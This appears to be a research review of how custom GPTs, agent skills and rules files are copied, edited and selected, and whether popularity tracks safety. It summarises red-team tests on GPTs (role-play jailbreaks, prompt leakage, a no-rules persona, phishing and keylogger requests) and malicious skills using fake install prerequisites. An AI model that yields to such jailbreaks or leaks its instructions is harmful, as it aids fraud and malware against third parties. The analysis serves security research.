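The last column is the best guide to copied behaviour. Xie's team found 36 identical sets of instructions in the GPT Store, but that count shouldn't be measured against all 662,294 apps, because the team had usable instructions for fewer than 2% of them. On FlowGPT they had usable instructions for 70% of apps, and the rate of near-identical instructions was more than 25 times as high as in the GPT Store. Prompts that anyone can read are presumably easier to copy, but part of the gap is an artefact, because researchers can only recognise a copy if they can also read the text it matches.

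The same problem affects every study that worked from a sample. Wei and colleagues drew 10,000 GPTs from a list of 100,000, so the chance that the sample included both a given original and its copy was only about 1%. They found 12 pairs from different builders with identical instructions, which suggests about 1,200 pairs on the full list. Even after this correction, the pairs would include at most 2,400 GPTs, or about 2% of the list. The estimate is rough because they sampled heavily used and lightly used GPTs separately.

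Reworded copies are harder to count. The method based on meaning flagged 17.5% of the 12,048 short prompts that Xie and colleagues could compare, including a third of those on FlowGPT. But two people who each write a short prompt for a translation bot will produce texts with nearly the same meaning without seeing each other's work. The true rate of copying in the six stores probably lies between the two methods' figures, and in the GPT Store it was probably a few per cent. None of the studies could include copies that people kept private or pasted into other products.

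### Copying a name

Xie's team found 7,119 apps in the GPT Store that shared a name with one of the 1,000 most popular, and another 5,834 with slight variations on those names. Many of these matches are probably coincidences. The most duplicated name was "Prompt Engineer", with 214 namesakes, followed by "Translator" with 154. After excluding very common names, the researchers were left with 654 popular apps and 2,871 name variations.

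People who copied a GPT's name seldom copied its instructions. None of the near-duplicate instructions that Zhang and colleagues found belonged to GPTs with the same name, and no two GPT Store apps in Xie and colleagues' data had both the same description and the same instructions. Under looser criteria, 227 apps did resemble another in name, description and instructions. But most imitators took either the name and description, to attract a popular GPT's visitors, or the instructions, to reproduce its behaviour under a new name. Counting GPTs that share a name is therefore a poor way to measure which behaviours were spreading.

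Clones broke the rules less often than name-copiers. Xie's team inspected a random sample of each by hand and judged 18 of 370 clones (4.9%) and 65 of 347 name-copiers (18.7%) to be malicious. "Malicious" is a rather strong word, because most violations in both groups were sexual, violent or illegal content. A few clones made fraudulent promises of high winnings. The researchers did not report a rate for apps that copied nothing, so it's unclear whether 4.9% is high.

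Most copies attracted little use. Of the 9,575 clones, 7,828 had fewer than 1,000 conversations, though the most popular had 27.5 million. Two of the most popular GPTs that copied another's name had different creators and nearly identical instructions, yet one had 13.0 million conversations and the other 4.2 million. This threefold difference suggests that much of their success came from something other than the instructions, such as the name, the timing or the place in the search results.

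### What made a GPT popular?

Use was concentrated in a small share of GPTs. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, analysed 334,000 GPTs from early 2024 and found that only 28.5% had more than 10 conversations. The top 12 in each category, about a hundred GPTs at most, accounted for roughly a third of all conversations. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the top 1% of GPTs drew 90% of daily use. The store's front page added to this concentration by displaying only around 200 GPTs, mostly ones that were already popular.

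User ratings of quality explain little of the difference. Su and colleagues took the 1,000 most-used GPTs in each of eight categories in March 2024, kept those with more than 10 ratings, and correlated the number of conversations with the average rating. The rank correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.153 to 0.071. The correlation with the *number* of ratings was much stronger, at 0.33 to 0.71, but this mostly shows that GPTs with more users get more ratings.

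Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between conversations and rating, which seems to contradict Su's result. The likely explanation is that over 80% of the GPTs in their data had no ratings. If unrated GPTs were counted as zero, the correlation mainly reflects the difference between GPTs that somebody used and GPTs that nobody used. Su's result is the better guide for GPTs with a real audience.

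Popular GPTs had also been updated more recently. Su's team divided the time since a GPT's last update by the GPT's age, so 0 means the builder has just updated it and 1 means the builder has never updated it. The 100 most-used GPTs in each category averaged 0.25 to 0.55, random ones 0.63 to 0.77, and little-used ones 0.83 to 0.96. Updates may attract users, but builders also have more reason to maintain a GPT that people use.

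Some of the popularity was fake. A GPT named "Scientific Calculator" went from 0 to 25,000 conversations in one day in March 2024 but gained fewer than 50 reviews, and Su's team suspected automated traffic. Builders had also formed groups to visit one another's GPTs. Rank depended partly on conversation counts, so fake conversations could later bring in real users.

Under these conditions, a trait could easily become common in conversations with GPTs without anyone preferring it. About a hundred GPTs accounted for a third of all conversations, so any trait their builders happened to write into most of them would reach a large share of conversations.

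### Were the popular GPTs safer?

Ogundoyin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of popularity with safety. They drew a random 5% of Beetrove, a public dataset of 349,000 GPTs found by a web crawler, and had 14,904 left after removing GPTs that had disappeared. *Unsafe by Design?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, explains that OpenAI's usage limits would have made even one test of the full dataset take about a year and a half.

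They report results for fewer than 14,904 GPTs. They considered only 200 GPTs in each of the two largest categories, "None" and "Other", and the counts for all nine categories add up to 4,648. Each GPT received one prompt for each of seven tests.

| Test | How a GPT failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Gave dangerous instructions in the guise of a story | 96.5% |
| Prompt leakage | Revealed its own instructions | 92.9% |
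| Phishing | Wrote a fake security email from a bank | 91.2% |
| Social engineering | Wrote a message to lure someone to a fake login page | 80.1% |
| Malware | Wrote code for recording keystrokes | 69.5% |
| Reverse psychology | Listed piracy sites when asked which ones to avoid | 51.4% |
| "Do Everything Now" | Took on a persona with no rules | 6.0% |

The researchers conclude that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. Of the 4,248 GPTs in the seven categories they tested in full, 31.36% failed six of the seven tests, 2.47% failed all seven, and only 20 (0.47%) passed every test. The paper's introduction gives 31.36% as the share that failed all seven, but the detailed counts contradict it.

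Selection can only favor safer GPTs if GPTs differ in safety, and 96.5% of them fail the role-play test, which leaves users hardly any safer ones to choose. Results vary more on the malware and reverse psychology tests, so selection could have had a larger effect there.

Ogundoyin's team scored each GPT's popularity and used the scores to divide every fully tested category into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. The score combined the number of conversations (weight 0.33), number of reviews (0.27), total stars (0.27) and average rating (0.13). Creation date had practically no weight. Total stars is the number of reviews multiplied by the average rating, so the number of reviews largely counts twice.

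They found GPTs in the middle and bottom popularity tiers to be more vulnerable than those in the top tier. The ranges they give do not show this clearly, because the top tier has both the lowest and the highest failure rates. Across categories and tests, rates ran from 0.63% to 99.25% in the top tier, from 2.11% to 99.13% in the middle, and from 1.87% to 98.19% at the bottom.

Individual figures are more useful. The researchers give failure rates for whole categories and sometimes for one tier of a category. Subtracting the tier from its category gives an approximate rate for the rest of the category.

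| Category and test | Tier | Failed in that tier | Failed in the rest of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other, reverse psychology | Bottom | 74% | 47% |
| Writing, reverse psychology | Bottom | 69% | 54% |
| Programming, malware | Bottom | 91% | 87% |
| Other, role-play | Bottom | 100% | 97% |
| Research & Analysis, malware | Bottom | 83% | 81% |
| Writing, role-play | Bottom | 98% | 96% |
| Productivity, social engineering | Top | 100% | 90% |

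The two gaps on reverse psychology are large and probably not just chance, even though the researchers presumably picked striking examples. They suggest that the least popular GPTs were more likely to list piracy sites. But the gap in the last row is statistically stronger than either, because it involves more GPTs and rates close to 100%, and there the popular GPTs did *worse*. The remaining gaps are only 2 to 4 points. If users or the store's ranking had favoured safe GPTs in general, the popular GPTs should have done better in most rows, and by larger margins.

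Ordinary significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat each GPT as an independent case. Zhao and colleagues found ten authors in the Beetrove data who had each published more than 1,000 GPTs. If one of these authors used the same protective paragraph in every GPT, or never wrote one, hundreds of GPTs would pass or fail together.

The results for the 20 GPTs that passed all seven tests are also inconclusive, with only a hint that safe GPTs were more popular than average. Ogundoyin and colleagues say that most of the 20 do not rank near the top, and suggest that their builders put security ahead of function. The published ranks place 10 in the top tier, 4 in the middle and 6 at the bottom. If popularity were unrelated to passing, about 7 would be in the top tier, and 10 or more would be there roughly one time in eight.

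A bigger problem is that the tiers hardly separate popular GPTs from unpopular ones. Barely a quarter of GPTs have had more than 10 conversations, so a top tier of 35% has to include many that almost nobody uses. In the Productivity category, a GPT with 300 conversations and five reviews ranked ninth out of 769, while the last eight had no conversations. The comparison is therefore largely between GPTs with a few users and GPTs with none. Any effect of safety on popularity would matter most among the top 1%, which had nearly all of the use, but the tiers average that group with many others.

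The popularity tiers don't show selection for or against safety. Over 90% of GPTs failed the phishing test at every level of popularity, so it's unlikely that store users were reliably finding the well-protected ones. Ogundoyin's team also cite an earlier study of 782 GPTs by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that over half violated OpenAI's policies and that popularity was unrelated to compliance.

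### Why vulnerability may be the wrong trait

The seven tests measure how a GPT responds to a hostile user. Someone who wants help with a recipe won't ask for a fake bank security email, so their experience is the same whether or not the GPT would write one. Users therefore had little opportunity to choose GPTs by whether they comply with bad requests. Compliance could still have spread by hitchhiking, if the GPTs that people liked for other reasons also tended to comply, but the tiers show no consistent sign of that.

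The tests also group together harms to different people. A GPT that writes keylogging code endangers third parties, while one that reveals its instructions mainly harms its builder and may be copied more often because copying it is easier. Counting both as vulnerabilities makes sense in a security audit, but selection could make one more common and the other less common. A GPT can also pass every test and still do harm in normal use if its builder designed it to.

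Timing is also a problem because Ogundoyin's team recorded popularity only once, in February 2025, for GPTs that builders had created by January 2024. If popular GPTs had turned out safer, the reason could have been that users preferred safe GPTs, that builders added protection after their GPTs became popular, or something else.

Zhang and colleagues' weekly data show that the second of these happened, at least for secrecy. They checked the 500 most popular GPTs 21 times between March and August 2024. Of the 196 that were on the list every time, 110 always revealed their instructions, 12 never did, and 36 revealed them at first but later refused. Because these GPTs stayed on the list, the change cannot have come from one GPT replacing another. Either the builders rewrote their instructions or OpenAI changed the underlying model. This is designer change, in the terms of the previous section,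 and a single snapshot would have made it look as if users preferred secretive GPTs.

Ogundoyin and colleagues plotted vulnerable GPTs by creation date and found that the curve flattened in January 2024. They suggested that better moderation or a slowdown in new GPTs might explain this. But Zhao and colleagues note that the newest GPTs in the Beetrove data date from about 20 January 2024, so the curve would have flattened then regardless of what builders did.

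To test for selection properly, researchers would have needed to record which GPTs had a certain trait in their instructions, such as a rule against giving medical advice, then count the copies other people made of each GPT and check whether those copies kept the rule. The recovered instructions would have made this possible in 2024, but copies were so scarce in the GPT Store that FlowGPT would have been a better place to try.

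### GPTs built for misuse

Shen and colleagues studied GPTs that were harmful by design, a topic closer to harm in normal use. Every two weeks from March 2024, their software searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words. By late October it had collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored them for violations of OpenAI's policies, and the researchers reviewed the results. They judged 2,051 GPTs (0.27%), made by 1,634 builders, to be misused. The violations covered ten areas, including fraud, malware, hate speech and pornography.

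This rate is far below the "over half" that Rodriguez and colleagues report, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Shen's team counted a GPT only if its name, description or suggested questions openly broke a policy. The 0.27% is therefore a minimum, since builders could avoid being counted by keeping those parts clean, and some did. A separate check of web addresses found 50 malicious domains connected with 446 GPTs, several of which posed as legitimate services such as trading platforms.

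The study also found that builders of misused GPTs were more likely than others to connect them to outside services. In the category of illegal activity, GPTs that used such services answered inappropriate questions more often, by 22.81% on average, than misused GPTs without tools. Zhao and colleagues found outside services in 7 of the 12 GPTs with the most conversations, compared with 2.96% of GPTs overall. If users chose GPTs for what these services could do, they might also have unintentionally favoured GPTs that were more willing to answer inappropriate questions.

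The wider figures don't support this. Of the 7,706 heavily used GPTs in Zhang and colleagues' study, only 2.6% used outside services, about the same as in the store as a whole. The advantage appears only in the top dozen, which is too few to separate the effect of the services from that of a well-known company or a skilled developer.

Removal changed the population of GPTs more abruptly than users' choices did. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later, the largest removal of misused GPTs in their data. Five builders then remade their GPTs. Removing a listing does not erase the text its builder wrote, so the new version can behave exactly like the old one, although it presumably starts with no conversations or ratings.

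## How are agent skills and instruction files copied, and how much do they change?

The GPT Store hid builders' instructions, so researchers had to extract them before they could look for copies. Skills are easier to trace because developers often keep them as plain files in public GitHub repositories, where the version-control program git stores each change as a dated commit. From these records researchers can estimate how many times people copy a skill and how much the copies differ from the original, both of which are needed to apply the Price equation.

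### Reconstructing who copied from whom

For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search by file size into slices small enough to retrieve in full. The collection shows which repositories hold a skill, but not which had it first.

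Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, added the dates by going through the git history of every file in the collection. After dropping forks, files without valid metadata and anything from before October 2025, when Anthropic introduced the format, Seddik had 1,612,846 distinct skills in 259,596 repositories. The reconstruction rests on four terms:

- An *adoption* is a repository acquiring a skill. Its date is that of the first commit with the file, or the repository's creation date if that is later, since a mirrored project can carry history older than itself.
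- A *lineage* is the set of versions of one skill that edits connect.
- A *copy event* is a commit that adds ten or more SKILL.md files, provided that a single earlier adopter held at least half of the lineages in it that already existed. That adopter counts as the source.
- A *transmission* is one lineage in a copy event that the source held first.

All remaining adoptions count as individual and have no source. Suppose a developer adds 40 skills in one commit, and 30 of them already exist elsewhere. If a catalogue held 20 of those 30 earlier, it is the source of 20 transmissions, and the other 20 skills are individual adoptions.

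Some installation programs record in a skill's folder where they copied it from and when. Seddik found 1,534 such folders and used them to check the method. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had the skill before the copier in 99.1%. But the method identified that source in only 26.7%. When several repositories had the same skills earlier, the method picks the one with the most of them, usually a catalogue. A catalogue that republishes a popular author's skills can therefore be listed as the source of copies that people took directly from the author.

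The dates are therefore good, but the file identified as a copy's parent is often the wrong one. These errors make any estimate of a particular repository's fitness unreliable, but they affect estimates for a trait much less. If the author's file and the catalogue's file are identical, they have the same trait value, so crediting a copy to one instead of the other leaves the covariance in the Price equation unchanged.

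Even imperfect dating is much better than none. Of the 20 repositories that looked like the largest sources in an undated network, 13 had adopted skills late and fell out of the top 20 once Seddik credited repositories only for skills they had held first.

### People copy catalogues

The reconstruction contains 2,193,119 adoptions. Most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. People copy whole catalogues or large bundles far more often than single skills, and almost all copies come from a few repositories. Most adoptions lead to no further copies, but some chains are long. For example, a skill called web-design-guidelines reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying.

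Seddik measures this unevenness with the dispersion parameter *k* of a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than equal prospects would allow. If an adoption leads to *m* further copies on average, the variance of that number is:

variance = m + m²/k

When k is large, the variance is close to m, as it would be if every adoption had the same prospects. When k is small, a few adoptions produce most of the copies. Seddik estimates that k is 0.086, which is very small. If m were 0.5 and every adoption had the same prospects, 61% of adoptions would lead to no further copy. With k = 0.086, 85% would lead to none, and the variance would be almost seven times as large.

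The method probably overstates the concentration somewhat. It favours catalogues when it assigns sources, and it misses small-scale copying because it counts someone who takes a single skill from a colleague's project as an individual adopter.

Repositories that have been copied more are also more likely to be copied again. Seddik modelled which earlier adopter people choose when they copy a bundle, accounting for each repository's age, stars and number of skills. The coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64, so a repository with twice as many past copies has roughly three times the odds of supplying the next bundle. For individual skills, the advantage grows less than proportionally with past copies.

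Copying skills in bulk makes it hard to infer users' preferences from copy counts. Someone who copies a catalogue of 200 skills has probably read few of them, and so copied most of them only because they were in the catalogue. Two million adoptions may contain only a few hundred informative choices, or fewer. A study of selection should probably treat the choice of a catalogue as one event, however many skills came with it.

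### How many copies are exact?

Destefanis and colleagues found 1,877,981 distinct texts among their 3.8 million SKILL.md files, and report that 50.5% of the files are byte-for-byte copies of another. That figure leaves out one file from each identical group, so the share of files with at least one identical copy is higher. GitHub forks explain few of the copies, because the search includes a fork only if it has more stars than its parent. But if a project stores the same skill in separate folders for two agents, both files are counted. The comparison also covers only the SKILL.md files, and the scripts stored beside two identical files may differ.

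Other collections have much lower rates. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted two skills as near-duplicates if the five-word sequences they shared made up an estimated 80% or more of all the sequences in either. By that measure, 26.9% of their 90,052 skills from a GitHub search had a near-duplicate, as did 65.0% of a curated set of 932. One skill for editing PowerPoint files appeared in 41 repositories. On the registry ClawHub the rate was 5.4%, but people may still copy its skills often, since someone who installs a skill from a registry gets a copy on their own machine and has no reason to list it again.

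*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate of copying, based on 137,470 skills from the registry SkillsMP. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of them. The study's software also looks for reworked copies by comparing the metadata, prose and code of two skills separately, then combining the results into a probability that one is a clone of the other. With a threshold of 0.80, it placed 66.8% of the skills in at least one clone pair. In 95.3% of the 1.06 million pairs, the two skills had different authors.

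The 66.8% is better read as an upper limit. In a test set where half the pairs were real clones, 95.2% of the pairs the detector flagged were correct, but real clones are very rare among the 9.4 billion possible pairs in the registry. If the detector wrongly accepted one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 940,000 false pairs. The stricter threshold should reduce such errors, but the largest cluster still contains 61,651 skills, 45% of the total. It's hard to believe that they all have a common ancestor, so chains of partial resemblance probably connect unrelated skills. Sha and colleagues had a similar problem when they matched skills by meaning. Depending on which of seven language models they used, between 49% and 93% of skills seemed to have a duplicate, and the matches they inspected were different skills on the same topic.

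The 95.3% figure mostly describes the largest families, because a skill with 100 copies produces 4,950 pairs while a skill with two copies produces only one.

It is easier to measure fidelity by starting from a known original. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, took 18,463 skills with at least 20 installs from the registry skills.sh and looked for copies in 5,876 ordinary projects on GitHub. They matched skills by name and then compared the texts:

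similarity = 2 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (combined length of the two texts)

A pair counted as reuse if its similarity was at least 0.1. Among 2,462 reused skills for software engineering, 1,841 (75%) had a similarity above 0.99 to the registry's version at the time of adoption. The true share is probably a little lower, since the method misses copies that people renamed or rewrote heavily, but this is the best available estimate of how closely copies match the original.

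But a faithful copy may not behave like the original. Seddik found that a third of recent copies between skill folders go from one agent's folder to another's, often unchanged, so skills stored for other agents refer to tools that only Claude Code has.

### Copies rarely keep up with their source

Gao and colleagues also report that 53% of the reused skills never changed after adoption. This is separate from the 75% that matched their source when adopted, since a project can edit a skill while importing it and then leave it alone, or import an exact copy and edit it later. Most of the copies were only months old, so the 53% would presumably fall with time.

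People who never update a copied skill miss any improvements later made to the original. Of the 1,295 copies that never changed, 40.2% had a source that did. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the source had changed, and 429 of those copies (62%) had diverged from the source instead of incorporating its new version.

Seddik finds much the same across GitHub, where only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. A study that Seddik cites found that 47% to 84% of copies of ordinary code take in security fixes. Seddik also followed groups of repositories that held identical versions of a skill. When any copy in a group changed, all the copies moved to the same new version only 11.1% of the time. The odds of this were 3.3 times as high when one owner controlled all the copies.

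Copies would look even more static in a single snapshot. A copy that has been updated to match its source is identical to a fresh copy of the new version, so someone without the history would miss about 70% of the updates.

Skills therefore behave more like separate organisms than custom GPTs do, since OpenAI could change all custom GPTs at once. When a skill's author adds or deletes a confirmation step, about four in five existing copies stay the same. These copies keep the version that was current when they were made, so old traits can persist long after the author has removed them from the original.

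### What do adopters change?

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, catalogued the changes. They started with all 67,264 public forks of six popular skill repositories and narrowed them down in steps:

1. They dropped forks with no activity later than five minutes after creation, which left 6,516.
2. They compared every branch of each fork (a branch is a parallel version of the project) with the original and removed shared history, which left 3,266 comparisons.
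3. They kept the 1,451 that changed a skill already present in the original.
4. They merged redundant branches, which left 1,220.
5. A language model labelled the changes, and two of the researchers checked 318 of the results. In the end, 1,126 branches contained at least one recognisable adaptation.

The labels cover 46 patterns. The most common is editing the metadata (18.2% of the 1,126 branches), usually the description that determines when an agent loads the skill. Adding a step to the procedure (17.8%) and adding a decision rule (15.1%) are the next most common. Translating the skill into another language and moving it to another tool account for 11.5% each.

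Wu and colleagues conclude that a published skill is "rarely adopted as is", while three quarters of reused skills were found to be near-verbatim. These findings seem to conflict because they are based on different samples.

| Study | Starting point | Result | Missing from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destefanis and colleagues | SKILL.md files that GitHub's search could find | 50.5% exact copies | Private projects and most forks |
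| Zhu and colleagues | Skills listed on SkillsMP | 14.6% exact copies, up to 66.8% with some resemblance | Copies outside the registry |
| Gao and colleagues | Skills in ordinary projects that match a registry skill | 75% near-verbatim at adoption | Renamed or heavily rewritten copies |
| Wu and colleagues | Forks whose owners edited an existing skill | 46 kinds of edit | Unedited copies |

Wu's team selected only branches in which someone had edited a skill, so their study shows what kinds of edits people make but not how common edits are. The 1,126 branches amount to fewer than 2 per 100 forks, but that isn't the rate of adaptation either, because many people fork a project and never use it. The most plausible reading of the combined evidence is that about three quarters of adopters take a skill unchanged and the rest make the kinds of changes Wu's team describes.

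### Confirmation steps and constraints

The edits that matter most for the spread of autonomy are those that make an agent check with the user more or less often. Wu and colleagues have a label for adding a step that requires the user's confirmation, but they give frequencies only for the ten most common patterns. This one is not among them, so it occurs in at most 9.2% of the branches. They have no separate label for removing such a step, which would presumably count as relaxing a constraint or deleting part of the procedure.

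The labels for constraints in general are more informative. 14.6% of the branches added a hard constraint (something the agent must or must not do) and 9.2% weakened or removed one, so people who edit skills tighten them about 1.6 times as often as they loosen them. One repository supplied 61.6% of the branches, but the balance is similar when that repository is given less weight (10.6% against 6.3%). Many of these constraints have nothing to do with safety, however. A rule about file names counts as much as a rule against deleting files. Only 1.9% of the branches added an explicit safety protection to the instructions, while 18.6% added text that a security scan flagged for review.

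Gao and colleagues recorded what kind of content each edit changed. Rules for dealing with the user, such as asking for consent before the agent merges code or deletes a branch, appeared in 63% of the skills in one sample, so adopters had plenty of opportunity to change them. Yet among 188 skills that people had altered on adoption, only three (1.6%) had a change to these rules. Since people altered only a quarter of reused skills, the rate for all reused skills would be about 0.4%.

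That estimate is based on three cases and excludes later edits, but it is so low that even a large error would not change the conclusion. In the earlier example of 100 agent configurations, adopters' edits reversed most of the effect of selection. If adopters tightened only 0.4% of the permissive copies and loosened none of the cautious ones, the permissive share would reach 0.498, almost the 0.50 that exact copying would give. For confirmation rules written into skills, the transmission term at adoption is therefore close to zero, and almost any difference in how often people copy permissive and cautious skills would show up in the population. Users can still override a skill through the agent's own approval settings, which these studies did not track.

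Skills change more as their owners maintain them. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 84,200 skills with more than three commits each, so their sample leans towards skills that people edit. In the 5,628 most active skills, 18.6% of changes concerned the steps for carrying out the task, 7.1% recovery from failure, and 4.7% checking the result. The last figure is low partly because only 35.2% of skills tell the agent to check its results.

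These later edits mostly add text. In locally written skills that Gao and colleagues followed over time, additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1, while people adapting a registry skill removed things almost as often as they added them. Common additions included new prohibitions. Skills therefore tend to gain rules as they age, but a longer list of rules is weak evidence that a skill is safer. Huang and colleagues ran a Cisco security scanner before and after 876 edits meant to improve security. The number of serious warnings fell after 133 edits, rose after 110 and stayed the same after 633.

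Seddik found that modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Owners' own edits added and removed capabilities about equally often. The gain came from owners replacing their copy with another version of the same skill. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this second round of copying would look as if owners' edits favoured adding capabilities. The versions people switched to were the more capable ones, but whether they switched for that reason is unknown.

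### Instruction files and system prompts

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md describe a particular project, so a whole file is less useful to strangers than a skill is. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in a study of 10,008 public repositories. After an adjustment for forks, 10.1% were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository, and in 75.5% of the matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. Madatha works for a software company and uses the results to argue for a tool that manages such files, but counting identical files leaves little room for bias. The files also seldom changed, and 58% had only one commit.

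Copying is more common at the level of single lines. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied the rules files for the code editor Cursor in 401 repositories and found that 28.7% of the lines appeared elsewhere in the data. Among repositories that were not complete duplicates, the average share of duplicated lines was 16.3%, but in ten of them the share exceeded 96%. Some of these lines came from a public collection of templates, and others from similar projects or the documentation of software the project used. Some matches are probably coincidences, especially stock phrases such as "Follow existing patterns".

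The duplicated share was higher for instructions about how the model should behave, such as asking clarifying questions when a request is unclear, than for facts about the project. These instructions make up only 8% of all lines, but they are the most likely to affect how much an agent does on its own, and they can move between projects unchanged.

A rules file can have several sources. Its owner might copy the tone from a template and the warnings from a library's documentation, then write the rest. For such files, tracing individual lines probably makes more sense than dividing the credit among the sources, because people usually copy a line whole or not at all.

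Much less is known about plain system prompts. Xie and colleagues' comparison of instructions on FlowGPT comes closest to a measurement. Pasting a prompt into private code leaves no public history. Developers may well borrow from the leaked system prompts of several commercial assistants, but none of these studies checked. A researcher could search public repositories for distinctive sentences from the leaked prompts, much as the phrase "Sorry, bro! Not possible." revealed copied protection instructions among custom GPTs.

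## What makes a skill spread, and does risk help or hinder it?

Most people who copy a skill don't change it, so the traits that spread depend mainly on which skills people choose to copy. The popularity figures on GitHub and the registries are a poor guide to those choices.

### What stars and downloads measure

Using the dated copy network, Seddik found almost no relationship between a repository's GitHub stars and the number of skill copies other repositories had taken from it. Stars also predicted future copying poorly. When Seddik ranked repositories on data from before 1 April 2026, the most-copied repositories later supplied 4.0 times as many copies as the most-starred ones. Ranking repositories by the number of skills they held worked about as well as ranking them by past copies.

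One reason may be that many sources are not famous. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects, not catalogues. Some owners also copy skills between their own repositories, so they don't need star counts to find those skills.

People can also buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within the same short periods. A real user who loses interest in GitHub can match the first pattern, so the study ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, the smallest batch that sellers usually offer. This left 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently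 run campaigns to get them.

Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all GitHub stars in any month, but they were concentrated in few repositories. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. Many of the repositories with campaigns were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those that GitHub had not deleted, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and phishing.

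Fake stars seem to attract few real ones. In He and colleagues' model, a 1% increase in a repository's real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the following month, while a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. The researchers caution that the link may not be causal, since an owner who buys stars may also run a poor project. Their data predate the skill format, so nobody knows how many skill repositories have bought stars.

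Download counts have similar problems. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, warns that people can inflate them. The researchers saw numerous malicious skills with significant download counts before the registry removed them.

### Why popular sources become more popular

Sources that have already been copied more tend to pull further ahead. Seddik's coefficient of 1.64 implies that a repository with 100 past copies has about 44 times the odds of supplying the next bundle as an otherwise similar one with 10. If the odds rose in proportion to past copies, the ratio would be 10. Seddik's result is a stronger form of the "rich get richer" pattern that researchers find in many online settings.

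The coefficient could be high for two reasons. People may copy from a source *because* others did, for instance after seeing it in a colleague's project or a list of recommendations. Or the source may be better than its rivals, which would explain both its past and future copies. Seddik's model does not account for the quality of a repository's skills, and nobody can rerun GitHub's history to check whether the same sources would become popular again.

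Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem for music by creating several histories. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they invited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their choices measured each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who did not know what others had chosen.

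The remaining visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eight "worlds", each of which started with zero downloads and kept its own counts. They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads.

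In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. It was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

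False information about popularity can have a lasting effect too. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A registry that sorts skills by installs resembles the ranked version of the music experiment. If a permissive skill and a cautious one are about equally useful, an early lead could decide which one reaches the top. The leading skill's traits would then spread through drift, even if no user preferred them. Developers can test a skill before they rely on it, which should make quality count for more than it did with songs. But the chance to test matters less when people copy whole catalogues. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and press coverage, than in their experiment.

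### Malice, vulnerability and capability

Studies of "risky" skills measure at least three different things, and selection could affect each of them differently:

- A *malicious* skill is one that its author designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords.
- A *vulnerable* skill has a weakness that could let an attacker in, such as installing the latest version of a software package without checking it.
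- A *capable* skill can do something powerful, such as running commands or sending files over the internet, that could cause harm if it went wrong.

Few skills are confirmed to be malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts a skill as malicious only if researchers have verified its harmful behaviour, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that study's total as 157 out of 98,380 skills, or about one in 630. The figure can be much higher on a registry where attackers are active. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but 86.3% of them use the same trick, a fake "prerequisite" that the user or agent has to install first. Most came from a few large campaigns, so the total reflects how much attackers uploaded more than what users chose.

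Vulnerabilities are far more common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. They sorted these skills by their most serious problem:

- 12.8% had only low-severity problems, usually careless habits such as leaving package versions open.
- 8.1% had medium-severity problems, such as unexplained use of administrator rights.
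- 5.2% had high-severity problems, such as disguised code or collecting passwords.

Liu and colleagues' description of the last group as likely malicious is probably too strong. The group's rate is more than 30 times the rate of confirmed malice in the larger study, and some of the high-severity patterns, such as downloading a script from the internet, also occur in honest software. When the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

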